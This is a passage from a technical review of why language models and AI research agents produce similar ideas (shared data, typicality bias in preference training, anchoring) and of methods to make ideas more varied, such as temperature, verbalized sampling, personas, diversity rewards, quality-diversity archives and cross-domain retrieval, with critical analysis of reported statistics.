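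Unrelated answers have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. Comparing these numbers with that baseline can exaggerate how alike the ideas are, because answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had studied. They compared pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% were above 0.8.

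Some similarity remains after this correction. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs had an embedding similarity above 0.8, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Repetition is also heavy when measured without embeddings, with 90% of the answers from the 43 models comparing time to a river. However, people have made that comparison since antiquity, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody has a matched set of human answers for comparison. They tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

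The same problem affects measurements of research ideas. Two methods for reducing sycophancy could be described in nearly the same words even though one changes the training data and the other changes the training objective. An embedding might place them very close together, although they could give quite different results when tested. Comparisons that hold the subject constant are more convincing. Chen, Zhao and Cohan gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same earlier papers and found a similarity of 0.83 between the two models' ideas. The similarity between each model's idea and the human one was lower, at 0.72 and 0.78.

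### Shared training data

A language model first learns to predict text, so the ideas it is most likely to suggest depend on its training data. If most articles on sycophancy recommend one technique, different models trained on those articles will all tend to suggest it.

Developers use much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to large shared collections, such as those derived from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and to similarities in how developers train their models. According to heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*, Wenger also suspects that shared data make models alike. This is plausible, but neither source tests it. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on separate data. Jiang and colleagues don't settle on a cause, partly because companies keep their training details secret.

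Shared training data can explain why models resemble one another, but not why each model repeats itself so much. If a model reproduced the variety in its training data, its answers would vary about as much as those of the people who wrote the data, so some later stage of training probably narrows them.

### Preference training and typical answers

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people systematically choose familiar text, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias.

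Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before preference training. Zhang and colleagues use this probability as a measure of how typical the answer is. The reward the model learns from is then

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $q$ is the true quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (A term that is the same for all answers to a prompt has no effect and can be left out.) Preference training looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. The best solution is

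$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta} \, \exp\bigl(q(x,y)/\beta\bigr)$$

If several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels out. Training then raises each original probability to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Because the power is greater than one, common answers become more common and rare ones rarer.

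Suppose a model can propose three equally good methods for an alignment problem and, before preference training, proposes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 2, preference training changes these shares to 78%, 17% and 5%. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 5, the shares become 95%, 4% and less than 1%, and the chance that nine independent agents all start with the same method rises from 0.2% to 64%.

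The formula also suggests how shared data and preference training could together make models' ideas more alike. If two companies' models start with the same three probabilities, they propose the same method 38% of the time. After each company applies its own preference training, with $\alpha/\beta$ at 5, the models propose the same method 91% of the time. The rate rises because both companies have strengthened the same initial tendency, even though neither copied the other.

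The example assumes the three methods are equally good. If one is much better, the quality term also favours it, so a team can't tell from convergence alone whether its agents have found the best method or only the most typical one.

According to the abstract of the conference version of *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues confirmed the bias in datasets of human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes the finding more specifically: people tend to choose answers that an untuned model considers more likely, even when both answers are equally correct. (Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, asks a model for several answers with their probabilities.)

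### Comparing models before and after each stage

The typicality explanation predicts that variety will fall during preference training. Researchers can check this with open models, whose developers release a version from each stage of training.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two versions of a model on 15 tasks. Both went through fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. The "Instruct" version fits the prediction fairly well: it lost 38% of the original model's diversity during fine-tuning, and its main collapse came during preference training. The "Think" version does not fit, because it lost 62% during fine-tuning, which left little for preference training to remove. The paper links this loss to the example answers, which came from only two other models. A third version, which went straight from the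 original model to reinforcement learning, typically kept 94% of the original diversity.

Other results differ on which stage of training matters most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the lack of variety to training models to follow instructions. Models in that study that were supposed to choose evenly among several options gave the same one more than 94% of the time.

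Preference training is therefore one cause of the narrowing, but probably not the only one, and the size of its effect depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match. None of these tests used research ideas. A simple next step would be to have an open model propose methods for the same alignment problem after each stage of its training.

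If typicality bias is an important cause, a team has another reason to give each agent different outside material. In the formula, adding a paper to the prompt changes $x$, and so changes which answer is most typical. It doesn't change the exponent that concentrates the answers, so agents that all read the same paper could still converge, but on a different idea.

### Anchoring on the papers supplied

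A model's ideas may also stay close to what it has just read, such as the survey and leaderboard that a team of AARs shares. Researchers call this anchoring.

The best evidence for anchoring comes from the single-prompt agent in Tang and Yang's study, which could not search for more papers. Its ideas stayed much closer to the five papers it had received, at a distance of 0.265, compared with 0.313 to 0.382 for the agents that could search. The other agents also revised their ideas over several steps, so the difference may not be due to search alone. Searching did little to increase breadth, or how much the ideas differed from one another, which was 0.546 without search and between 0.541 and 0.570 with it.

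Anchoring can't fully explain the likeness between models either, since neither Wenger and Kenett nor Jiang and colleagues gave their models any papers. More detail about the same papers doesn't seem to make ideas more varied. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan replaced the abstracts with summaries of the full papers, Qwen3-8B's ideas became narrower and those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly changed.

Anchoring could still make a team's ideas more varied if each agent reads something different. Si and colleagues' agent repeated itself even with a new selection of papers in every prompt, but those papers were all on the same topic. Papers from different fields would differ much more, and a trial could test whether that is enough to make the ideas more varied.

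## Getting more varied ideas without outside material

Developers can make a model's ideas more varied without giving it papers from other fields, sometimes by changing one setting or adding a line to the prompt. If these methods work as well as outside material, a team has little reason to search other fields. A fair trial of exposure to other fields should therefore compare it with the best of these methods, as well as with an ordinary prompt.

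Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, tried several methods on one task, inventing products under $50 for college students. Most of the tests used GPT-4o. For each method, they calculated the average distance between pairs of ideas in a set of 100.

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| One idea in each fresh session | 0.452 |
| Making each idea "bolder", twice | 0.575 |
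| Plain request, temperature 0 | 0.618 |
| Plain request, temperature 1 | 0.679 |
| Random Shakespeare sonnets in the prompt | 0.686 |
| Short drafts, then revising them to differ | 0.698 |
| Random design constraints | 0.735 |
| Random personas | 0.757 |
| Ideas pooled from four companies' models | 0.763 |
| Students' own ideas | 0.773 |

These are product ideas, not research ideas, and the comparison measured only variety, so it doesn't show whether any method made the ideas worse. The pool of four models did well mainly because some of its models produced varied ideas on their own. The best one scored 0.756 by itself.

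### Sampling temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to a list of probabilities. Temperature, $T$, rescales that list:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, a higher temperature makes them more even, and a temperature near 0 makes the model pick the most likely token nearly every time.

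In theory, raising the temperature can exactly undo the narrowing from typicality bias. When $\alpha/\beta$ is 2, preference training cubes the probabilities of equally good methods, so a temperature of 3 would restore their original shares. But temperature applies to every token, not just those that determine the method, so at 3 the model would also pick unlikely words throughout each sentence and the text would stop making sense.

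The usable temperature range is much smaller. Going from 0 to 1 closed about two-fifths of GPT-4o's gap with the students, but Terwiesch and colleagues found that the output often became unstable above 1. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) found a similar limit with a small Llama model. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 made its molecules more varied without making more of them invalid, but at higher settings they met the design constraints less often. For stories, poems and everyday problems, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) found that novelty rose with temperature and then fell as quality dropped.

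Raising the temperature to about 1 therefore adds variety with little loss of quality, but raising it further lowers quality more noticeably. Since 1 is a common default, many teams already have most of the variety they can get without that loss. *Intent Factored Generation* proposes a way to get more, by sampling a few keywords for an idea at a high temperature and writing the full text in a separate step. An alignment agent could sample a one-line description of a method in place of the keywords.

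### Asking for different ideas

Asking GPT-4o for one idea in each of 100 fresh sessions produced the lowest score in the table. No session had any record of the others, so the model kept proposing similar products. When it wrote ideas in batches of 100, its earlier ideas were in its context, and the average distance rose from 0.452 to 0.679. Alignment agents that work in parallel without sharing anything also have no record of each other's ideas, so the forum in the 2026 trials may prevent a good deal of repetition.

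A record of earlier ideas is not enough to prevent repetition. Si and colleagues still got 95% duplicates. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) attributes the repetition to two separate problems. Different sessions start from the same place, and early ideas within a session constrain later ones. For example, if a model's first fitness product is a device that tracks progress, many of the next ones will have sensors too. Deng and colleagues address the second problem by having the model draft short titles, revise them until they differ, and only then write out the ideas. A similar procedure raised GPT-4o's score in the table from 0.679 to 0.698.

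The wording of the request affects how varied the ideas are. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o make each idea bolder and then bolder again, the ideas became more alike, and the model added a scent to many of them. Wenger and Kenett got more varied answers by asking for bold ones at the outset, so the repeated revision may have caused the similarity. An alignment agent that keeps revising its method to be "more novel" could likewise add the same fashionable component every time.

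A team can also ask for more ideas. As the number of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. The hardest student idea to match was still far from any AI idea, at 0.711. More ideas also mean more tests, which is a problem when each test takes half an hour of training.

### Verbalized sampling

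Zhang and colleagues ask for several answers and a probability for each. An alignment version of the prompt might be:

> Propose five training methods that could reduce sycophancy in this model. Give each one a probability, and include only methods whose probability is below 0.10.

They reason that asking for one joke produces the most typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied list. Lowering the threshold in the prompt makes the answers even more varied.

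On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. But much of this gain may come from asking for several answers at once. On a scale from 1 to 4, human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list of five and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two kinds of list on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities using a plain list and 87% using probabilities, while a small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

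The quality of the poems stayed about the same. Smaller models wrote somewhat worse with this kind of prompt, and larger ones lost less.

None of these tests used research ideas. In the closest one, Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions and then trained smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics benchmarks without this training, 36.1% after training on questions from verbalized sampling, 34.3% with questions from plain lists and 30.6% with questions written one at a time. Variety improved the scores here, but every question was used for training, whereas a research team keeps only its best idea.

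### Personas

Random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, were the most effective way in the table to vary a single model's ideas. Random constraints, such as a product that must fold flat into an envelope, came next. The sonnets, in effect a random-material control, barely changed the result. Putting different text in each prompt was therefore not enough, and Terwiesch and colleagues suggest that the text may have to connect with the task. Whether a paper on immunology makes an agent's ideas more varied could likewise depend on whether the agent can relate it to the alignment problem.

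Stranger personas did not steadily increase variety. Personas as odd as Martians produced ideas less like the students', but those ideas were still similar to one another.

Deng and colleagues recommend using ordinary people as personas rather than famous innovators. Texts often mention Elon Musk and Steve Jobs together, so a model may associate both with the same ideas. The researchers measured variety by sorting ideas for fitness products by meaning rather than comparing embeddings, which are sensitive to wording. Ordinary personas made sessions differ more from one another but made each session more repetitive, since every idea had to suit the same person. Combining personas with the draft-and-revise procedure solved the repetition, and the resulting set of ideas was more varied than the one people produced.

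In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini propose, criticise and revise ideas on seven AI topics, including safety and factuality, with 100 ideas per topic for each set-up. Some proposers had a persona such as "Physics-AI" or "Psychology-AI", which is close to exposing them to another field without giving them any material from it. This raised the share of non-duplicate ideas from 77% to 81%. When GPT-4 ranked these ideas together with those from the ordinary set-up, they took 45% of the top ten places (50% would mean no difference). Giving the persona to the critic had the opposite effect, with 76% non-duplicates and 55% of the top places. These differences are small, but they suggest a slight trade-off between variety and quality. An experiment that gives agents physics papers should also include an agent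 with only the physics persona for comparison.

### Discussion between agents

In the same experiment, having the model repeatedly criticise its own ideas increased variety more than personas did. The share of non-duplicate ideas rose from 69% with no criticism to 77% after one round and 86% after four, while the judge's preferences hardly changed. Some of the gain may be superficial, because a revision that adds detail can push two similar ideas below the similarity threshold without changing either method.

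Discussion among several agents can narrow the range of their ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents discussed a topic and wrote a research proposal together. Each kind of group produced 1,000 proposals on 20 topics.

| Group | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Early-career researchers with no leader | 8.08 |
| A senior expert leading juniors | 6.93 |
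| Several levels of seniority | 6.08 |
| No assigned roles | 5.57 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 |

The group of experts from different fields comes closest to cross-domain exposure, and its proposals were the least varied. They also scored highest, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88 for the early-career group, although the judge was DeepSeek-V3 itself. Chen, Tong and colleagues think the experts converged on safe generalities that suited everyone. That would fit models' tendency to combine whatever they read, since the experts were asked to synthesise their fields.

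They attribute the overall pattern to expertise combined with hierarchy or fixed roles. But the groups led by a senior expert had the second-highest score, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Having agents write down their own ideas before the discussion helped, and dividing them into random subgroups kept them disagreeing for longer. By contrast, the alignment agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's trial all read the same survey before proposing anything.

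### Training that rewards variety

The methods so far leave the model unchanged. Developers can also train it to produce better ideas with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can raise the average quality of the ideas without improving the best one. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) trained a model on the measured results of its own AI research ideas. On one task, the average accuracy the model's ideas achieved rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best result in each round showed no clear upward trend.

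One remedy is to include variety in the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply the two:

$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} \times \text{share of the other answers that differ from this one}$$

A classifier decides whether two answers mean the same thing, and each answer's score is its quality multiplied by the fraction of the other answers it differs from. Suppose a model proposes eight methods, and six of them are versions of self-training. Each of the six differs from only two of the other seven, so one with a quality of 0.8 scores $0.8 \times 2/7 \approx 0.23$. A method unlike all the others scores 0.5 if its quality is 0.5, but a bad one with a quality of 0.1 still scores only 0.1.

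The combined reward improved both the variety and the quality of answers to general and creative requests. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08, while the combined reward raised it to 5.49. The model trained with the combined reward also won more quality comparisons (55% compared with 49%).

The best evidence for technical ideas comes from *REI*, in which Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose software improvements, using the history of past code changes and whether each had worked. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the ideas converge on a few families of methods while the wording stayed varied. Measures of wording changed by 2% to 8%, and measures of method families by 18% to 29%. A more accurate scoring model made the convergence worse, raising the largest family's share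 from 49% to 62.5%. A precise automatic score may therefore increase convergence in alignment research too.

Their correction labels each idea with its family and subtracts more reward from ideas in families that usually score well. It exempts the best idea of each family in every batch, so a strong idea isn't penalized for belonging to a popular family. One test used records from a public contest in training a small language model quickly.

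| | Largest family's share | Top idea in the right family | Any of eight ideas in the right family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 39% | 78% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 62.1% | 22% | 70% |
| With the correction | 33.5% | 43% | 91% |

The last two columns are all multiples of 1/23, which suggests there were only 23 test cases. On unfamiliar tasks, the correction did worse than the model before reinforcement learning when only the top idea counted (29% compared with 50%), but better when any of eight ideas could count (93% compared with 71%). In a commercial recommender system, where a coding agent built and tested the ideas, the correction raised the chance that at least one of three ideas worked from 79% to 83%, but raised the chance that the first idea worked by only one percentage point. Variety seems to help mostly when a team can try several ideas,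 which alignment teams can do.

This kind of training needs access to the model's weights and many scored examples, so it costs far more than a new prompt.

### Keeping the best idea of each kind

Hill-climbing usually discards an idea that scores badly, even if it is the only one of its kind. Quality-diversity search keeps such ideas in an archive. In the most common version, MAP-Elites, a program sorts ideas into a grid and keeps the best in each cell. At each step, as *DéjàQ* (2026) describes it, the program picks an idea from the archive, changes it, scores the result and finds its cell. The new idea stays if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the idea already there.

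Suppose an archive for weak-to-strong supervision starts with three ideas, with invented PGR scores:

| | Uses one model | Uses several models |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the training data | 0.60 | empty |
| Changes the training objective | 0.45 | 0.30 |

An agent proposes a new way to filter data with one model, and the idea scores 0.58. Its cell already has an idea that scored 0.60, so the program drops the new one, even though it scored higher than both ideas in the bottom row. The next proposal has several models vote on the labels and scores 0.20, the worst result so far. Its cell is empty, so the program keeps it. Later the program picks the voting idea for revision, and the new version scores 0.65, the best in the archive. A search that kept only the top three ideas would have kept those that scored 0.60, 0.58 and 0.45 and discarded the voting idea.

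The choice of grid affects both the variety and the quality of solutions. *LEVI* (2026), a system that uses language models to evolve algorithms, shows this on a scheduling problem. With its full design, the archive's best solutions came from four of five families, and the top one scored 50.4. With a less informative grid, 77% came from two families, and the top score was 49.3. A third version, which started without a set of promising solutions, had the most varied archive, but it was filled with low-scoring solutions.

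If a developer defines the grid by known alignment methods, a method from another field might have no cell of its own, which is the same problem as with entropy. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) partly avoids this by dividing each niche into four bands according to how far a candidate differs in function from known ones.

An archive can also grow without spreading out. In *QD-Rec* (2026), the archive kept gaining entries after about 100 evaluations, but the average distance between them hardly changed. This is probably because a language model admitted any entry it judged different from its nearest neighbours, so new entries filled gaps in the region already covered.

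An archive never loses its best idea, so the drawback of variety is the time spent testing ideas in weaker cells. A small grid needs few tests. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) filled 15 to 20 cells with 30 candidates, and a team of alignment agents can easily test that many in two days.

Many of these systems also divide the search into "islands", each with its own archive. In *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine algorithms, a few of the best programs move to a neighbouring island at fixed intervals. An alignment team could open its forum only every few hours, so that each agent had time to develop a different method before seeing which one was working best.

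## Systems that bring in material from other fields

Several research groups have built systems that collect ideas from earlier papers or other fields and put them into a language model's prompt. Most report more novel or more varied ideas. However, of these, only PaperGym directly compared material chosen for the problem with material picked at random, and the random material did about as well.

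*SCIMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2024), an early example, gave GPT-4 and older models a problem from language-processing research along with "inspirations" from past papers. These were solutions to similar problems, related entries in a graph of tasks and methods, or titles of papers cited by the paper the problem came from. After the model proposed an idea, a program found the 20 most similar ideas in the literature and prompted the model to revise its idea if any were too close. With the best-performing inspirations, human raters judged 56% of the revised ideas more novel after one revision. But revisions often just added popular components, such as graph models. In 85% of comparisons, raters found the original paper's idea clearly more novel and technically deeper than GPT-4's.

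SciMON's inspirations for these problems all came from language-processing papers. Searching by similarity tends to return closely related work anyway. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) gives the example of looking for ways to make models reason reliably in unfamiliar situations. A similarity search finds other techniques for improving reasoning, while following links between concepts can lead to work on causal representation. Later systems find more distant work by rewording the problem before they search.

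### Restating a problem without its vocabulary

*Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (Kargupta, Mehri et al., 2026) describes Idea-Catalyst, a system that starts from a research problem stated in one or two sentences. A language model first splits the problem into questions and writes each one twice, once in the field's own terms and once without them. For a problem about people working with AI, one question was how a system should decide whether to take the initiative or defer to the person. Without the field's terms, the question became "When should control be exercised versus withheld?"

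The model then reads papers from the problem's own field and sorts the questions into largely resolved, partly addressed and unexplored. For the partly addressed questions, it identifies what remains unsolved and restates that without the field's vocabulary too.

Next, the system picks distant fields that may have faced the same difficulty and searches each one using that field's own terms. It drops a field if most of the papers it finds there are irrelevant. It extracts concepts from the remaining fields, along with an explanation of how each concept works. One example is the finding in psychology that people balance sticking to a goal against switching when conditions change. The system combines these concepts with methods from the original field to form deliberately incomplete "idea fragments". Finally, it ranks the fragments by comparing them in pairs.

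The table below applies these steps to a problem in which a weak supervisor has to judge a stronger model. The example is invented, not the output of any system.

| Step | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Goal | Train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels |
| One question | Which of the weak model's labels should the strong model learn from? |
| Unsolved part | Nobody has correct labels that would show where the weak model goes wrong |
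| Restatement | How can we tell how often a judge is wrong if nobody knows the right answers? |
| Search | Epidemiologists estimate the accuracy of medical tests when no perfect test exists |
| Translation | Estimate two weak models' error rates from how often they agree, then weight their labels accordingly |
| Ranking | Compare this idea with others, such as one from auditing |

The epidemiologists' method gives two imperfect tests to two groups of people with different rates of disease. Let $\pi_j$ be the share of group $j$ who have the disease, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the tests' chances of detecting it, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ their chances of correctly clearing a healthy person. Both tests come back positive with probability

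$$P_j(+,+) = \pi_j s_1 s_2 + (1-\pi_j)(1-c_1)(1-c_2)$$

The other three combinations of results have similar equations. Because the four probabilities add up to one, each group provides three independent equations. Two groups provide six, which is enough to solve for the six unknowns.

This only works if the tests make mistakes independently and are equally accurate in both groups. Blood tests that detect different substances may come close to this, but language models often make the same mistakes. Suppose two weak models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly but share most of their mistakes, so that they agree 90% of the time. The method, which assumes that they are equally accurate and err independently, would estimate their accuracy at about 95%. The strong model would then learn their shared mistakes.

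Machine-learning researchers already use similar methods to combine labels from several human annotators, so the idea is also less new than it sounds. An agent that followed these steps would still have to check whether the borrowed method was new to the field and find a way to handle shared mistakes.

### What the 21% and 16% gains mean

Kargupta and colleagues tested Idea-Catalyst on 400 papers that had each borrowed an idea from another field. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, generated ideas given only each paper's problem. An LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, then compared each idea with the one in the published paper.

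In the first of two baselines, the model named useful fields and searched them, and it mostly chose computer science. In the second, Guided Dual-Retrieval, the model read papers from the problem's own field and then searched distant fields, but did not look for unsolved questions or restate them. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the system's output to the published paper's, averaged over cut-offs of the top one, two and three ideas.

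| | Insightfulness of borrowed concepts | Novelty of ideas | Usefulness of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of fields | 22.9 | 16.9 | 38.6 |
| Guided Dual-Retrieval | 73.2 | 68.8 | 66.7 |
| Idea-Catalyst | 85.0 | 83.4 | 66.1 |

The reported gains over Guided Dual-Retrieval are relative increases of 21% in novelty and 16% in insightfulness, or about 15 and 12 percentage points, but usefulness did not improve.

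It is hard to believe that a 14-billion-parameter model's ideas were more novel than published ones 83% of the time. SciMON's human raters strongly favoured the published ideas, although they judged different models on different problems. The published ideas in the 83% comparison may also have been at a disadvantage, because Qwen3-14B had condensed each one from its paper's abstract.

The judge's instructions for insightfulness also stated that non-obvious perspectives typically come from fields distant from the problem's own. This favours a system that chooses distant fields, even if the concepts it finds there are no more helpful. Idea-Catalyst took 11% of its sources from computer science and engineering, compared with 20% for Guided Dual-Retrieval.

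Kargupta and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed or simplified. Removing both the split into questions and the search of the problem's own field lowered the novelty figure from 83.4 to 80.8. Replacing the pairwise ranking with a simpler one lowered it to 82.8. Both figures are still far above the baseline's 68.8, so much of the gain probably comes from something else. It may come from the restatement, which both reduced versions kept.

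Six PhD researchers tried the system on problems from their own work. They gave its ideas an average of 3.22 out of 5 for novelty and 3.00 for usefulness. They did not rate ideas from a baseline, so their ratings can't confirm the judge's finding.

Idea-Catalyst's sources were also less evenly spread across fields than Guided Dual-Retrieval's, with an entropy of 0.68 compared with 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. For many AI problems, Idea-Catalyst drew mostly on psychology, so a team of agents that all used it might converge on psychology instead of on a familiar alignment method.

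### Recombining parts of papers

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried a much simpler approach in *The Ramón Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation*. In the late thirteenth century, Ramon Llull designed a device that combined concepts on rotating discs, which he hoped would produce new knowledge. The modern version combines items from lists of themes, domains and methods, such as the theme "less is more", the domain of confidence calibration and a neural network design called Mamba. A language model then turns the combination into a research idea, in this case a way to train smaller Mamba models whose confidence better matches their accuracy.

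Zhao and colleagues extracted 682 themes, 633 domains and 866 methods from 7,483 conference papers. There are about 374 million ways to combine one theme, one domain and one method, so the system is very unlikely to run out of ideas, but it is difficult to find the good ones.

Zhao and colleagues measured diversity by dividing the number of different words in the ideas' titles by the total number of words. Random combinations scored 0.41, compared with 0.21 for combinations of the most popular elements and 0.29 for two earlier idea generators. The random version could use each element only once, which almost guaranteed it a higher score. Its titles also had the least in common with those of papers at a later conference. Zhao and colleagues warn that diversity doesn't show that ideas are novel or useful.

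They also tested how much of real research consists of such combinations. A model could break 99.5% of the papers' titles into a theme, a domain and a method. Given only those three parts, it could reconstruct a roughly similar title for 16.4%. Much of what makes an idea specific therefore seems to be how its parts fit together, and random combination leaves the language model to work that out.

### Searching through analogies

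Another system makes the fit between two fields explicit. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, had models follow structure-mapping theory. In the first step, a model lists the objects $O_p$ in a problem and the relations $R_p$ between them, then finds an analogous problem in another field. The analogy is a pair

$$a = (M, R_a), \qquad M: O_p \leftrightarrow O_a, \qquad R_a \subseteq R_p$$

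where $M$ matches the objects in the two fields and $R_a$ contains the relations they share. The prompt tells the model to match objects by function, not by surface similarity. In the second step, a model searches the other field for an existing method that works on those relations.

One problem concerned an implant that releases a cancer drug into the body. The model matched the implant to a leaking underground storage tank, the drug to the contaminant, and healthy tissue to protected water. The search then returned software that predicts how pollution spreads through groundwater.

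Shen and colleagues compared this system with two baselines on 50 biomedical problems. One was a plain request for solutions, and the other was a prompt to name useful fields and then search them, without building an analogy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash together produced 150 solutions per problem with each approach.

| | Vendi score of solutions |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 5.8 |
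| Other fields, no analogy | 8.3 |
| Other fields, with analogies | about 15.9 |

The analogies therefore raised the score by 173% over a plain request and by 90% over a search of other fields without them. The second comparison matters more, because both approaches used outside fields and two model calls per solution. Without analogies, models that were told to search other fields named only seven or eight different ones in 150 attempts. A developer who tells alignment agents to "look at other fields" may get the same lack of variety.

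Four biomedical AI researchers compared 50 pairs of solutions, one from the analogy system and one from the search without analogies. They judged the analogy-based solution more novel 78% of the time, but they considered only 67% of the analogy-based solutions reasonable, compared with 86% of the others.

Shen and colleagues then had a coding agent build one promising analogy-based solution for each of four problems. One solution came from chess programs, which score a piece partly by the square it stands on. The agent adapted this method to predict the properties of short genetic sequences from the positions of their units. The resulting model beat a simple linear model in 11 of 12 tests, and a version with additional features matched or beat the best published result in four.

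Another solution used mixture models from economics to predict how much individual cells vary in their response to a drug. Combined with an existing method, it reduced the error in the predicted spread of responses from 1.65 to 0.13.

These results show that a method found through a distant analogy can work, but not that analogies find better methods than a plain request does, because Shen and colleagues built none of the baselines' solutions for comparison. A statistician might well have suggested a mixture model without thinking of economics. They also didn't test randomly chosen analogies, which would have shown whether the match between the two fields mattered.

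### A comparison with random material

Choi and Song (2026), in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize*, did include a random-material control. Their system, PaperGym, works with seed ideas, which are short descriptions of a problem and a method. An agent extracted 1,167 seed ideas from 446 papers and checked each one against its source. The papers cover seven areas: language models, multimodal models, computer vision, reinforcement learning, search and recommendation, speech, and robotics.

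PaperGym rewords a research problem in the vocabulary of each area and looks for seed ideas that address similar problems. For a problem $q$, the set of seed ideas it retrieves is

$$S(q) = \bigcup_{d \in D} \text{Top-}k\bigl(\phi(\rho_d(q)), L\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the set of seven areas, $\rho_d(q)$ is the problem $q$ reworded for area $d$, $\phi$ turns text into an embedding, and $L$ is the whole library. The wording stays the same for the problem's own area. PaperGym takes the three closest seed ideas for each of the seven versions, so a problem gets at most 21.

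GPT-5 proposed methods for 30 machine-learning problems under four conditions: with no material, with 21 seed ideas from the problem's own area, with the cross-domain seed ideas that PaperGym retrieved, and with 21 seed ideas drawn at random from the library. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared methods in pairs and judged which was more novel.

| Cross-domain material against | Wins | Losses | Ties | p-value | 95% interval for the true win rate |
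|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No material | 18 (60%) | 12 (40%) | 0 | 0.36 | 41% to 77% |
| Same-domain material | 20 (67%) | 9 (30%) | 1 | 0.06 | 49% to 85% |
| Random material | 14 (47%) | 16 (53%) | 0 | 0.86 | 28% to 66% |

Choi and Song conclude that models benefit from seeing diverse methods but do not yet reliably use the reason for choosing particular ones. The data are too weak to establish either claim.

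### What 30 problems can establish

If cross-domain material made no difference, each comparison with the no-material method would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would be

$$p = 2\sum_{i=18}^{30} \binom{30}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.36$$

Chance alone would produce such a result more than a third of the time, so even the advantage over no material is not established. The evidence for an advantage over same-domain material is stronger, but its p-value of 0.06 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

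The test was also too small to detect a moderate benefit reliably. With 30 problems and no ties, cross-domain material would need at least 21 wins to reach significance. If its true win rate were 60%, it would get that many only about 18% of the time. The number of problems needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 60% win rate is approximately

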